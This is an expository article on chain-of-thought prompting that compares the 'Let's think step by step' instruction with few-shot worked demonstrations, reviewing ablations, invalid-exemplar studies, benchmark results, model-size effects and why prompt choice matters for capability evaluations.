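# "Think step by step" instructions and worked demonstrations as ways to elicit reasoning from language models, and how to compare them fairly

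## The two methods and the four prompts that must be compared

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is a way to get a language model to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. In few-shot CoT, the user places a few questions with worked solutions before the real question, and the model continues in the same style. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version. In zero-shot CoT, the user adds a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" after the question and gives no worked solutions. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) tested this version a few months later.

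It is easy to misjudge which version works better, because two prompts that look like alternatives often differ in more than one respect.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. To get a whole answer, software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, as many times as the answer needs. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

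$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the model together with the rule for picking a token, and $\oplus$ means "append". The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so that the same prompt should always give the same output. Both of the 2022 papers used it. The alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities.

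Text that a language model has already written can help it reach a later answer by carrying intermediate results forward. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They lose anything they worked out but did not write down. A language model is in roughly this position, because nothing carries over from one step to the next except what it could recompute from the text. If it writes "120 seats", the number 120 becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

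A model can also do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, since each step passes through a fixed number of layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this limit precise for the transformer, the standard design of language models. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many calculations the model can do one after another. With $T$ written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which splits into parallel parts, needed no written steps. On the other three, where each step depends on the last, as in repeated squaring, models without written steps needed a great many layers or failed, while fairly shallow models with written steps succeeded.

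The theorem is about what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which is very different from what a given model does when prompted. An experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) is closer to practice. A small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, was trained to give products directly. It had trouble multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. The same model was nearly perfect when trained with written steps.

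Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, give a different account, based on how many options the model has to choose among. Suppose a task has $N$ possible answers. In their analysis the error of a direct answer grows as $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ is roughly the number of dimensions the model uses to represent the text. A chain of thought splits the choice into smaller ones with $m_1, \dots, m_n$ options, whose product is $N$, and the bound on the error then grows as the sum

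$$m_1^{2/d} + m_2^{2/d} + \dots + m_n^{2/d}.$$

When $d = 2$, choosing directly among a thousand possible answers takes 1,000 units, but making three choices among ten takes only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Splitting a problem into steps can also increase the total. With $d = 4$ and only four possible answers, choosing directly takes 2 units, while two yes-or-no steps take about 2.8. So on this account, writing out steps should help with large problems and can hurt on small ones.

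Nadgir and colleagues checked one consequence on the model Qwen3-32B. When the model had to answer school mathematics problems immediately, its uncertainty, measured as entropy, was about the same as when it predicted the next word of ordinary English text. Its uncertainty was about ten times smaller when it predicted the next token of a worked solution. People wrote the solutions, so the result shows that correct steps are easy to follow, but not whether the model would have found them.

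Levy and colleagues argue that the written reasoning is not a faithful record of how the model got its answer, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) cites evidence that many reasoning tokens may not influence the decision. This matters less for a comparison of accuracy, where only improvement in the final answers counts.

### Shots and kinds of model

A prompt is the text that the user supplies. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot" standard. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples of the task, called exemplars or demonstrations; Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, only an instruction or the bare question. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights.

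Brown and colleagues remarked that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person might not know what form the answer should take. This matters because an exemplar conveys what an answer should look like and can also convey how to solve the problem, so a higher score with exemplars could come from either. Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model learns a new task from its exemplars or recognises one from its training.

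How much a model needs exemplars depends on its training. A base model, such as the original GPT-3, has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer and then continue with more questions and answers of its own. The appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that the experimenters dealt with this by cutting off most models' output at the next "Q:". They did not do this for InstructGPT, which is instruction-tuned, meaning that its developers trained it further to follow instructions. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this kind of training especially improves zero-shot ability when it uses human feedback.

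A reasoning model has had a different kind of training, which leads it to produce a long chain of thought whatever the prompt. This complicates the vocabulary, because a prompt with no exemplars and no request for reasoning gets a direct answer from many older models, but a reasoning model may write pages of steps before it answers.

### One problem, four prompts

A short word problem can illustrate the four prompts. A shop has 18 lamps, a third of them are red, and half of the red ones need a new bulb. How many red lamps need a new bulb? The answer is 3. The prompt writer chooses whether to include exemplars and whether to request written reasoning, which gives four possible prompts. The few-shot prompts below have one exemplar to save space, but Wei and colleagues used eight for most of their arithmetic tests.

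| | No exemplars | With an exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | A shop has 18 lamps. A third of them are red, and half of the red lamps need a new bulb. How many red lamps need a new bulb? The answer is | A train has 6 cars with 20 seats each. Passengers fill 15 seats. How many seats are free? The answer is 105. A shop has 18 lamps. A third of them are red, and half of the red lamps need a new bulb. How many red lamps need a new bulb? |
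| **Chain of thought** | A shop has 18 lamps. A third of them are red, and half of the red lamps need a new bulb. How many red lamps need a new bulb? Let's think step by step. | A train has 6 cars with 20 seats each. Passengers fill 15 seats. How many seats are free? Six cars with 20 seats each make 120 seats. 120 − 15 = 105. The answer is 105. A shop has 18 lamps. A third of them are red, and half of the red lamps need a new bulb. How many red lamps need a new bulb? |

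Kojima and colleagues illustrate the same four prompts with one example chosen to make the point, a problem about a juggler's 16 balls that requires halving the number twice. GPT-3 halved it only once under both direct prompts, answering 8, and got the correct answer of 4 under both CoT prompts.

Comparing few-shot CoT with a zero-shot direct answer cannot show how much the worked solutions help, because moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right adds exemplars and written reasoning at the same time. Separating their effects requires the other two cells. Kojima and colleagues tested all four prompts on the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002, with eight exemplars in the few-shot prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the zero-shot direct prompt scored 10.4% and few-shot CoT 48.7%, a difference of 38.3 percentage points. Adding exemplars with bare answers raised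 the zero-shot direct score to only 15.6%, a gain of 5.2 points, while adding the instruction alone raised it to 40.7%, a gain of 30.3. For this model on this test, most of the difference came from getting the model to reason in writing, which did not require worked solutions.

The sizes of the two effects also depend on which is added first. Exemplars raised the score by 5.2 points when the model answered directly and by 8.0 when it reasoned, a difference that a single figure for "the value of examples" would hide.

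Wei and colleagues avoided changing two things at once by comparing few-shot CoT with few-shot direct answers. This comparison cleanly tests whether worked steps beat bare answers in the exemplars. It cannot establish whether the exemplars were necessary, and as Kojima and colleagues pointed out, the original work reported no zero-shot baseline.

Even in the full table, the two prompts in the bottom row differ in more than their exemplars, because the zero-shot CoT prompt has a trigger phrase and the few-shot CoT prompt does not. When Kojima and colleagues added the phrase to the exemplars, the GSM8K score rose from 48.7% to 51.5%.

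### The tests

Most of the results that follow come from eight sets of questions. The sets differ in the form of answer they require, and so in the score a model would get by guessing.

| Test | Content | Answer format | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 short arithmetic word problems with several steps | Number | About 0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems, 1,319 in the test set | Number | About 0% |
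| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions, 5,000 in the test set | Number or formula | About 0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater | Mixed | From about 0% to 50%, depending on the task |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Choice of four | 25% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Choice of four | 25% |
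| StrategyQA | Questions that need several unstated steps | Yes or no | 50% |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday situations | Choice of five | 20% |

One StrategyQA question is whether a pear would sink in water. The model has to recall the density of a pear without being told to, then compare it with that of water. Random guessing would score about 50% on such yes-or-no questions, whereas a score of 50% on GSM8K means the model solved about half the problems.

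Some of these tests are now easy. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, scored 88.7% on GSM8K with zero-shot CoT in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025).

### Why evaluators care

A test score depends on both the model and the prompt. Aali and colleagues ran six models on seven benchmarks and changed little except the prompt. Switching from a zero-shot direct prompt to zero-shot CoT raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. The gain varied widely. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B rose from 35.2% to 50.0%, while the score of the reasoning model o3 Mini did not change.

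Giving each model its best prompt changed the rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. Some changes are small enough to be noise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini, but they were within a few points of each other under both the standard and best prompts. The change on GSM8K is more convincing. GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% under the standard prompt but led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each model had its best prompt.

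A weak prompt is a nuisance for a company choosing a chatbot, but it is worse for somebody trying to find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, because it makes the model look safer than it is. Evaluators call the work of bringing out what a model can do "elicitation". The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines it broadly as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities so as to measure the full range it can likely attain. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as prompt engineering.

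METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, includes chain-of-thought reasoning in the minimum set-up in its guidelines for eliciting capabilities (METR, 2024). It calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it, as when a bug cuts off the task instructions, and "real" if there is no obvious fix, as when a model reasons badly about a difficult technical idea. By that standard, a wrong answer from a model that had no room to reason before answering looks spurious. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

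The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. That figure covers tools and multi-step agent set-ups as well as prompts, so chain of thought can account for only part of the gain.

Published work often omits the information readers need to judge this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models from 2022 to early 2026. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. In the rest, readers cannot tell whether a low score came from a model that reasoned and still failed or from one with reasoning turned off.

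## How worked demonstrations elicit reasoning

Before few-shot CoT, researchers who wanted a model to reason in writing usually trained it to do so. Wei and colleagues trace this approach to Ling and colleagues (2017), who trained a model from scratch to solve mathematics word problems through steps in ordinary language. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe and colleagues (2021) instead fine-tuned GPT-3, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts, in this case GSM8K problems with full solutions written by crowd workers. The fine-tuned model solved 33% of the test problems, and 55% when a second model, called a verifier, picked the most promising of several attempts.

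In the same year Nye and colleagues, in *Show Your Work*, applied the idea to computer programs. To predict the output of a Python program, their model first wrote the intermediate result of each line on a "scratchpad". This worked better than predicting the output directly. They also tried scratchpads in few-shot prompts, but this did worse than fine-tuning, as *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* notes in a footnote.

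Training of this kind requires a large set of good solutions, which take far more work to write than bare answers. Ordinary few-shot prompting requires only a handful of examples, but it did poorly on reasoning tasks and often hardly improved as models grew. Few-shot CoT combined the two approaches by including a few written solutions in the prompt.

### The prompt and its results

In one of Wei and colleagues' exemplars, someone with 23 dollars buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. The solution multiplies 5 by 3, subtracts 15 from 23 and gives the answer as 8. They wrote eight exemplars like this, none needing more than a couple of steps, and used the same eight for four sets of word problems: GSM8K, SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS, a collection that includes MultiArith. For the fifth set, AQuA, which consists of multiple-choice algebra questions, they used four exemplars with solutions from its training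 data. They did not tune the wording. The exemplars in the baseline prompt gave only the answers, without the solution steps.

The table gives GSM8K accuracy for Google's LaMDA and PaLM models and for the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The GPT-3 sizes are presumed, since OpenAI had not confirmed them.

| Model | Bare answers in exemplars | Chains of thought in exemplars | Gain |
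|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

With eight examples, PaLM 540B narrowly beat the 55% that Cobbe and colleagues had reached by fine-tuning GPT-3 on a whole training set and adding a verifier. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, did better still, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%.

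The gains were much smaller on easy problems. On MultiArith, where problems take several steps, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33.8% to 91.7%. On SingleOp, a part of MAWPS where problems take only one operation, it fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. The model had little room to improve on SingleOp, and one-step problems also require little intermediate reasoning. Results outside mathematics were mixed. PaLM 540B gained 9.2 points on StrategyQA but only 1.8 on CommonsenseQA, where GPT-3 and Codex both got worse.

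Wei and colleagues concluded that few-shot CoT helps only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. PaLM 62B's gain of 20 points fits this conclusion badly, but the general pattern is clear enough, since the smallest models in every family lost accuracy. They wrote fluent but illogical chains, and often repeated themselves or never reached a usable answer. To see what size changed, Wei and colleagues read 45 of PaLM 62B's mistakes. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20 and left out a step in 18, and the 540B version corrected a large share of both kinds. But larger models also get more training compute, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The threshold also no longer holds, since the far smaller Qwen3 4B now does well on GSM8K with no exemplars.

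Arithmetic mistakes account for few of the errors the best models still made. When Wei and colleagues used a program to redo the arithmetic in PaLM 540B's chains of thought, the model's GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

### What the three ablations rule out

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out whether the rest works without it. Wei and colleagues ran three, each with its own kind of exemplar:

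- In the "equation only" version, the exemplars had an equation before the answer and no sentences.
- In the "dots" version, they had a row of dots, as many as there were characters in the equation.
- In the "reasoning after answer" version, they had the full chain of thought, but the answer came first.

These are the results for LaMDA 137B.

| Exemplars contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
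| Bare answer | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Equation only | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Reasoning after answer | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Chain of thought | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

The equation-only result depends on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, equations alone didn't help, so the benefit of a chain of thought there can't come just from writing down a sum to evaluate. On ASDiv, equations alone gave 5.8 of the 6.5 points gained with a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems are too hard to translate into an equation in one step. In their example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. The model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. This happens to equal 9, the correct answer, but the model evaluated it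 as 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out 5 points for the second period, then added 4.

The dots test whether a model benefits just from producing more tokens before it answers, since each token adds another round of computation. They did not help on any of the four sets. This fits the idea that chains of thought help by carrying intermediate results forward, because dots carry none. It is weaker evidence that extra computation alone doesn't help, because LaMDA had not been trained to use dots, and there were only as many dots as characters in an equation, which is much shorter than a chain of thought.

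Putting the reasoning after the answer is the most informative of the three tests of what exemplars do. Accuracy stayed at the baseline even though the prompt held exactly the same worked solutions, which suggests that reading them is not enough to remind the model of the relevant mathematics. On a task where the model had to join the last letters of two names, LaMDA scored 77.5% with a chain of thought before the answer and 0% with one after it. So good solutions in the prompt help only if they lead the model to write its own steps before it answers.

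These results come mainly from one model, which scored poorly on GSM8K even with the full method. Reordering the exemplars changed its GSM8K scores by only about 0.4 points, so order doesn't explain a gap of 8 points, but the ablations might look different in a model that scores higher with the full method. Wei and colleagues also ran the ablations on PaLM 540B for GSM8K and published the results as a chart.

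### Different writers and different examples

Few-shot CoT improved LaMDA 137B's accuracy on GSM8K even when other people wrote the exemplars. The model scored 6.5% with bare answers and 14.3% with the original worked solutions. When two other co-authors wrote their own solutions to the same eight questions, it scored 15.5% and 17.6%. With three random sets of eight problems from the GSM8K training data and the crowd workers' solutions, it scored 12.6% or 12.7%. A deliberately terse version of the original solutions produced the lowest CoT score, 11.1%, still well above the score with bare answers.

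On other tasks, accuracy depended much more on who wrote the exemplars. One task was to determine whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. The model scored 99.6% with the first writer's exemplars, but 77.5% and 71.4% with the other two writers', where guessing would score about 50%. In preliminary trials on another task, reversing a list of five items, two of the co-authors could not write exemplars that worked at all, while a third wrote some that let the model solve the task perfectly. Wei and colleagues mention this only briefly, but it counts against the view that the content of the exemplars hardly matters.

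### Exemplars with bad reasoning

A worked exemplar shows what the task is, what form the answer should take, and a way to solve the problem. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by corrupting one of the three and keeping the others intact.

The idea came from simpler tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell when random labels replaced the correct ones in the exemplars. The exemplars helped by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format, so the models were hardly learning the task from them.

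This does not always hold. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) used the exemplars most similar to each test question and found that random labels hurt performance a lot on almost every dataset. A plausible reason is that a model relies on the label of a near-identical example, so a wrong label does more harm.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, applied the idea to reasoning. They rewrote the solutions in Wei and colleagues' eight exemplars so that the steps made no sense, but the final answer was still correct in seven. In one exemplar, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

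They also tried exemplars whose steps were out of order, and others whose solutions solved a different problem, with different people, objects and numbers. The table shows accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions. The first two models are successive versions of InstructGPT, and Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained directly on chains of thought, including arithmetic ones.

| Exemplars contain | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
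|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Steps out of order | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Reasoning about another problem | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Text-davinci-002 still scored 39.5% when Wang and colleagues gave it exemplars with nonsensical reasoning. Its steps were nearly always valid when its final answer was right, and they could not tell its chains from those it wrote after valid exemplars. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason in training, and that the exemplars mostly specify what kind of text to produce.

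Their headline figure is that invalid exemplars keep over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. This figure includes the 15.4% of problems that the model could already solve without any reasoning. Above that baseline, valid exemplars added 33.1 percentage points and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% of the benefit. The share is 76% for PaLM and 92% for text-davinci-003. These shares are still high, but the loss of about a quarter of the benefit in the first two models is not negligible.

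The difference between valid and invalid exemplars is too large to be noise, though Wang and colleagues come close to suggesting that it is. On 196 questions, only one of the two prompts led text-davinci-002 to the right answer. The valid exemplars did better on 134 of these and the invalid ones on 62. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as a sign that validity has no strong connection with the quality of the output, but if the two prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would be about five standard deviations from the expected 98 to 98.

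The bottom two rows of the table show that text-davinci-002 did follow its exemplars in some respects. When the exemplars' solutions were about a different problem, it scored worse than with no reasoning at all. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its chains and found that 15 had drifted from the question, often to stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers on a bus. These exemplars also end in the wrong answer (21 for the chocolate problem), so the lower score could be partly due to wrong answers and not only to irrelevant steps.

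Flan-PaLM is the clearest case of exemplars serving only as a signal to write out steps. It scored about 64% after any exemplar that included written steps, however garbled, and 21.8% after exemplars that gave only answers.

Critics objected that Wang and colleagues had used too few tasks and that these were fairly easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, therefore repeated the test on all 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, with three exemplars for each. One of their invalid exemplars reasons that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. Another simplifies a logical expression on the grounds that "English does not permit multiple negatives". Averaged over the tasks, exemplars with valid reasoning did best, those with invalid reasoning came close behind, and both beat exemplars that gave only answers.

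While writing these, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published exemplars for at least three of the tasks already contained mistakes. One exemplar changes −41 to −61 halfway through, then multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123. The original researchers confirmed the errors, but their exemplars had still raised accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, Codex, which they chose because it gained the most from chains of thought. The best prompt also varied from task to task, which the average doesn't show. Some of the invalid exemplars are partly valid. The one with multiple negatives begins by correctly stating the order in which to apply "not", "and" and "or", which helps with the task.

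### Exemplars from another task

Kojima and colleagues instead left the reasoning intact but took it from a different subject than the test questions. They gave text-davinci-002 exemplars from CommonsenseQA, in which each solution describes the kind of thing the answer must be, then gives the chosen option. The test questions were mathematical and came from AQuA, which has lettered options like CommonsenseQA, and MultiArith, which requires a number.

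| Prompt | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot direct answer | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| CommonsenseQA exemplars | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Exemplars from mathematics | 39.0% | 88.2% |

Kojima and colleagues were surprised by how much commonsense exemplars helped with the algebra problems in AQuA. The borrowed exemplars gave 57% of the improvement that proper ones gave on AQuA, compared with 13% on MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues took this difference as support for the view that models mostly use exemplars to infer a repeated format.

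In percentage points, however, the two improvements are nearly identical, 9.5 on AQuA and 9.3 on MultiArith. Proper exemplars added very different amounts, 16.6 points on AQuA and 70.5 on MultiArith. One could equally say that borrowed exemplars add about nine points whether or not the format matches. We can't choose between these descriptions with only two test sets, which differ in difficulty and in the odds of guessing right as well as in format.

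A sample output in the paper's appendix suggests what went wrong on MultiArith. The question is how many points a group earns for recycling 14 pounds and then 2 pounds of paper, at one point for every 4 pounds. After the CommonsenseQA exemplars, the model replied in a single sentence, with no calculation, that they would earn 3, when the correct answer is 4. The exemplars' solutions are only two sentences long and contain no calculations, and the model seems to have imitated them. If this output is typical, the exemplars did harm mainly because they led the model to skip the working, and less because they ended in a letter. With the instruction alone, the model scored 78.7%.

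Proper exemplars score 88.2% on MultiArith in this test but 93.0% in the paper's main comparison, a difference of about 29 questions out of 600. Kojima and colleagues don't explain the difference beside either figure. They may have used fewer exemplars in this test. In the main comparison, two exemplars scored 84.8%, and two different sets of four scored 89.2% and 90.5%. The order of the exemplars could also explain the difference, since they ran each few-shot experiment only once. Neither explanation would change the conclusion, because 27.0% is far below both 88.2% and 93.0%.

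### Do exemplars only teach format?

The evidence suggests that exemplars mainly show a model what to write and that the reasoning comes from its training. When the reasoning in the exemplars is invalid, models still keep about three quarters or more of the benefit and write valid steps themselves. The instruction to think step by step contains no reasoning, yet it gave text-davinci-002 most of the improvement on GSM8K that exemplars did. Models with more relevant training also lost less from invalid exemplars, so newer models might lose even less.

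The claim that worked demonstrations teach format is true only if "format" is defined broadly. Exemplars with bare answers also show how an answer should look, but they help little. "Format" would have to include writing steps before the answer, keeping them in order, sticking to the question and calculating when the question needs it, which is more than the word usually means.

Besides the format, the invalid exemplars also keep real questions from the task, and nearly all their final answers for GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard are correct, so a model could still work out from them what kind of problem it faces. Wang and colleagues also ran a test on factual questions, using four invalid exemplars, two of which reach a wrong answer as well. One concludes that the founder of the Versus fashion line died of intoxication, when in fact he was shot. On a scale from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002 scored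 39.4 with these exemplars, 45.2 with valid ones and 20.6 with exemplars that gave only answers, so the invalid exemplars again provided about three quarters of the benefit of valid ones. However, the model could have recognised the task from the other two exemplars, which still had correct answers.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Models had seen a vast amount of school mathematics in training, so it's no surprise that they didn't need to learn it from eight more examples. Exemplars are more likely to teach something when the procedure is unfamiliar, as in joining the last letters of names. Wang and colleagues left such tasks out because every step has the same wording and there is no order to scramble. Given exemplars with chains of thought, PaLM 540B solved almost all the two-word names and 63.0% of the four-word names, although every name in the exemplars had two words. With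 exemplars that gave only answers, it failed on the longer names. This suggests that the model applied a procedure from its prompt, but it isn't proof, because text-davinci-002 reached 57.6% on a similar four-word task with only the instruction. A large model can therefore sometimes find the procedure by itself. The reversed lists are stronger evidence, because all three co-authors knew what format they wanted but only one found steps that the model could follow.

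## How the instruction elicits reasoning

If exemplars help mainly by getting a model to write steps before it answers, a plain request for steps might help in much the same way. In 2020, before few-shot CoT existed, some GPT-3 users posted dialogues online in which they led the model through mathematics problems one step at a time, but a person had to guide every solution. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the person with a fixed sentence, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". They thought GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for working through problems and that the prompt only had to trigger one.

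The published outputs are not impressive. Given f(x) = x*x and asked for f(f(3)), GPT-3 correctly found that f(3) is 9, then concluded that f(f(3)) is 27, when the answer is 81. For an analogy question from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, it listed four sensible steps for choosing an answer but did not carry them out. The instruction made the model write steps, but these examples gave no reason to think that its answers improved.

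A year later, Kojima and colleagues measured the effect of one phrase, "Let's think step by step", using it unchanged on 12 sets of questions covering arithmetic, common sense, symbol manipulation and logic. They describe the earlier sentence as specific to one task. This is a little unfair, since Reynolds and McDonell called it generic and tried it on both mathematics and analogies, though they did not test it on whole sets of questions against a baseline.

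### Two prompts for each answer

Unlike an exemplar that ends with "The answer is 8", an instruction to think doesn't show the model how to present its result, so the answer could appear anywhere in the text, in any form. Reynolds and McDonell proposed interrupting the model and inserting the words "Thus, the correct answer is". After every token, they calculated how likely the model was to write those words next, and they inserted them when the probability peaked.

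Kojima and colleagues used a simpler procedure with two prompts. In their example, the model has to work out how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds if he throws 25 punches a minute.

1. The first prompt contains the question, followed by "Let's think step by step." The model writes that Joe throws 25 punches in one minute, 3 × 25 = 75 in three minutes and 5 × 75 = 375 in five rounds.
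2. The second prompt repeats the question, the phrase and the model's own reasoning, then adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continues with "375".
3. A program takes the first number in this continuation. If the model had written "probably 375 and 376", the program would have taken 375.

For multiple-choice questions, the second prompt ends with "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and the program takes the first capital letter as the answer. The wording that extracts the answer therefore varies by task, while the phrase that elicits the reasoning stays the same.

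The appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* adds that most models could write no more than 128 tokens at a time. In one example, the model reached this limit while setting up an equation for the income from six chocolate bars at $3 each. The second prompt then extracted an answer from the unfinished reasoning, and the model gave $12 instead of the correct $18.

### Where the phrase helped

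The table shows the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on ten of the 12 tests, without exemplars. It leaves out StrategyQA and Coin Flip because the direct scores were below 13% on yes-or-no questions, too far below chance to be a sensible baseline.

| Test | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% | +61.0 |
| Last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% | +57.4 |
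| GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% | +30.3 |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3% | 52.4% | +21.1 |
| Date Understanding | 49.3% | 67.5% | +18.2 |
| AQuA | 22.4% | 33.5% | +11.1 |
| SingleEq | 74.6% | 78.0% | +3.4 |
| SVAMP | 58.8% | 62.1% | +3.3 |
| AddSub | 72.2% | 69.6% | −2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% | 64.6% | −4.2 |

As with exemplars, the gains are largest where the answer depends on several steps in a row. The phrase made little difference on SingleEq and AddSub, which contain easier arithmetic problems that do not need several steps. Kojima and colleagues count SVAMP as a clear success and SingleEq as a tie, but the gains on the two are almost identical. On PaLM 540B, the phrase left the SVAMP score unchanged at 63.1%, so SVAMP also looks more like a tie.

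A net gain can also hide losses. Adding the phrase raised PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. It corrected the model's answers to 35.3% of the problems but made its correct answers wrong on another 4.8%. According to the paper's appendix, some of these losses had nothing to do with reasoning, because the phrase sometimes made PaLM produce endless line breaks.

The phrase did not raise the score on CommonsenseQA. Kojima and colleagues argue that the chains of thought were still often reasonable, and that the phrase improved the reasoning in a way the score did not measure. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that toy cars are found in children's rooms and children's rooms are in houses, so it chose "house", but the official answer was "child's room". Of 50 wrong answers they read, 62% contained a commonsense mistake and 28% a logical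 one.

But the scoring also favoured the model. When asked what is likely to satisfy someone's curiosity, it answered "A, B, C, D, or E" and was marked correct, because the program took the first letter and A was the right answer. Of 50 correct answers, 22% had a faulty chain of thought, mostly because the model had failed to settle on one option. Direct answers contain no reasoning to compare with these chains, so there is little evidence that the phrase improved commonsense reasoning.

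Better models have not changed this result. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on CommonsenseQA. Nine did worse with zero-shot CoT than with a direct answer, and the largest gain was 1.6 points. On GSM8K, all 14 models gained more than 20 points over a prompt that told them to answer immediately.

### Model size

In 2022 the phrase helped only large models. Kojima and colleagues tried it on five models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters. None scored above 3.2% on MultiArith with the phrase, and four scored slightly higher without it. On GSM8K, the phrase raised PaLM 540B's score by 30.5 points, but it raised PaLM 8B's only from 2.1% to 2.4% and PaLM 62B's from 7.0% to 10.5%.

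PaLM 62B gained 20 points from worked exemplars but only 3.5 from the instruction. It could evidently write useful steps after seeing examples, so a low score with the instruction alone is poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

### Typical mistakes

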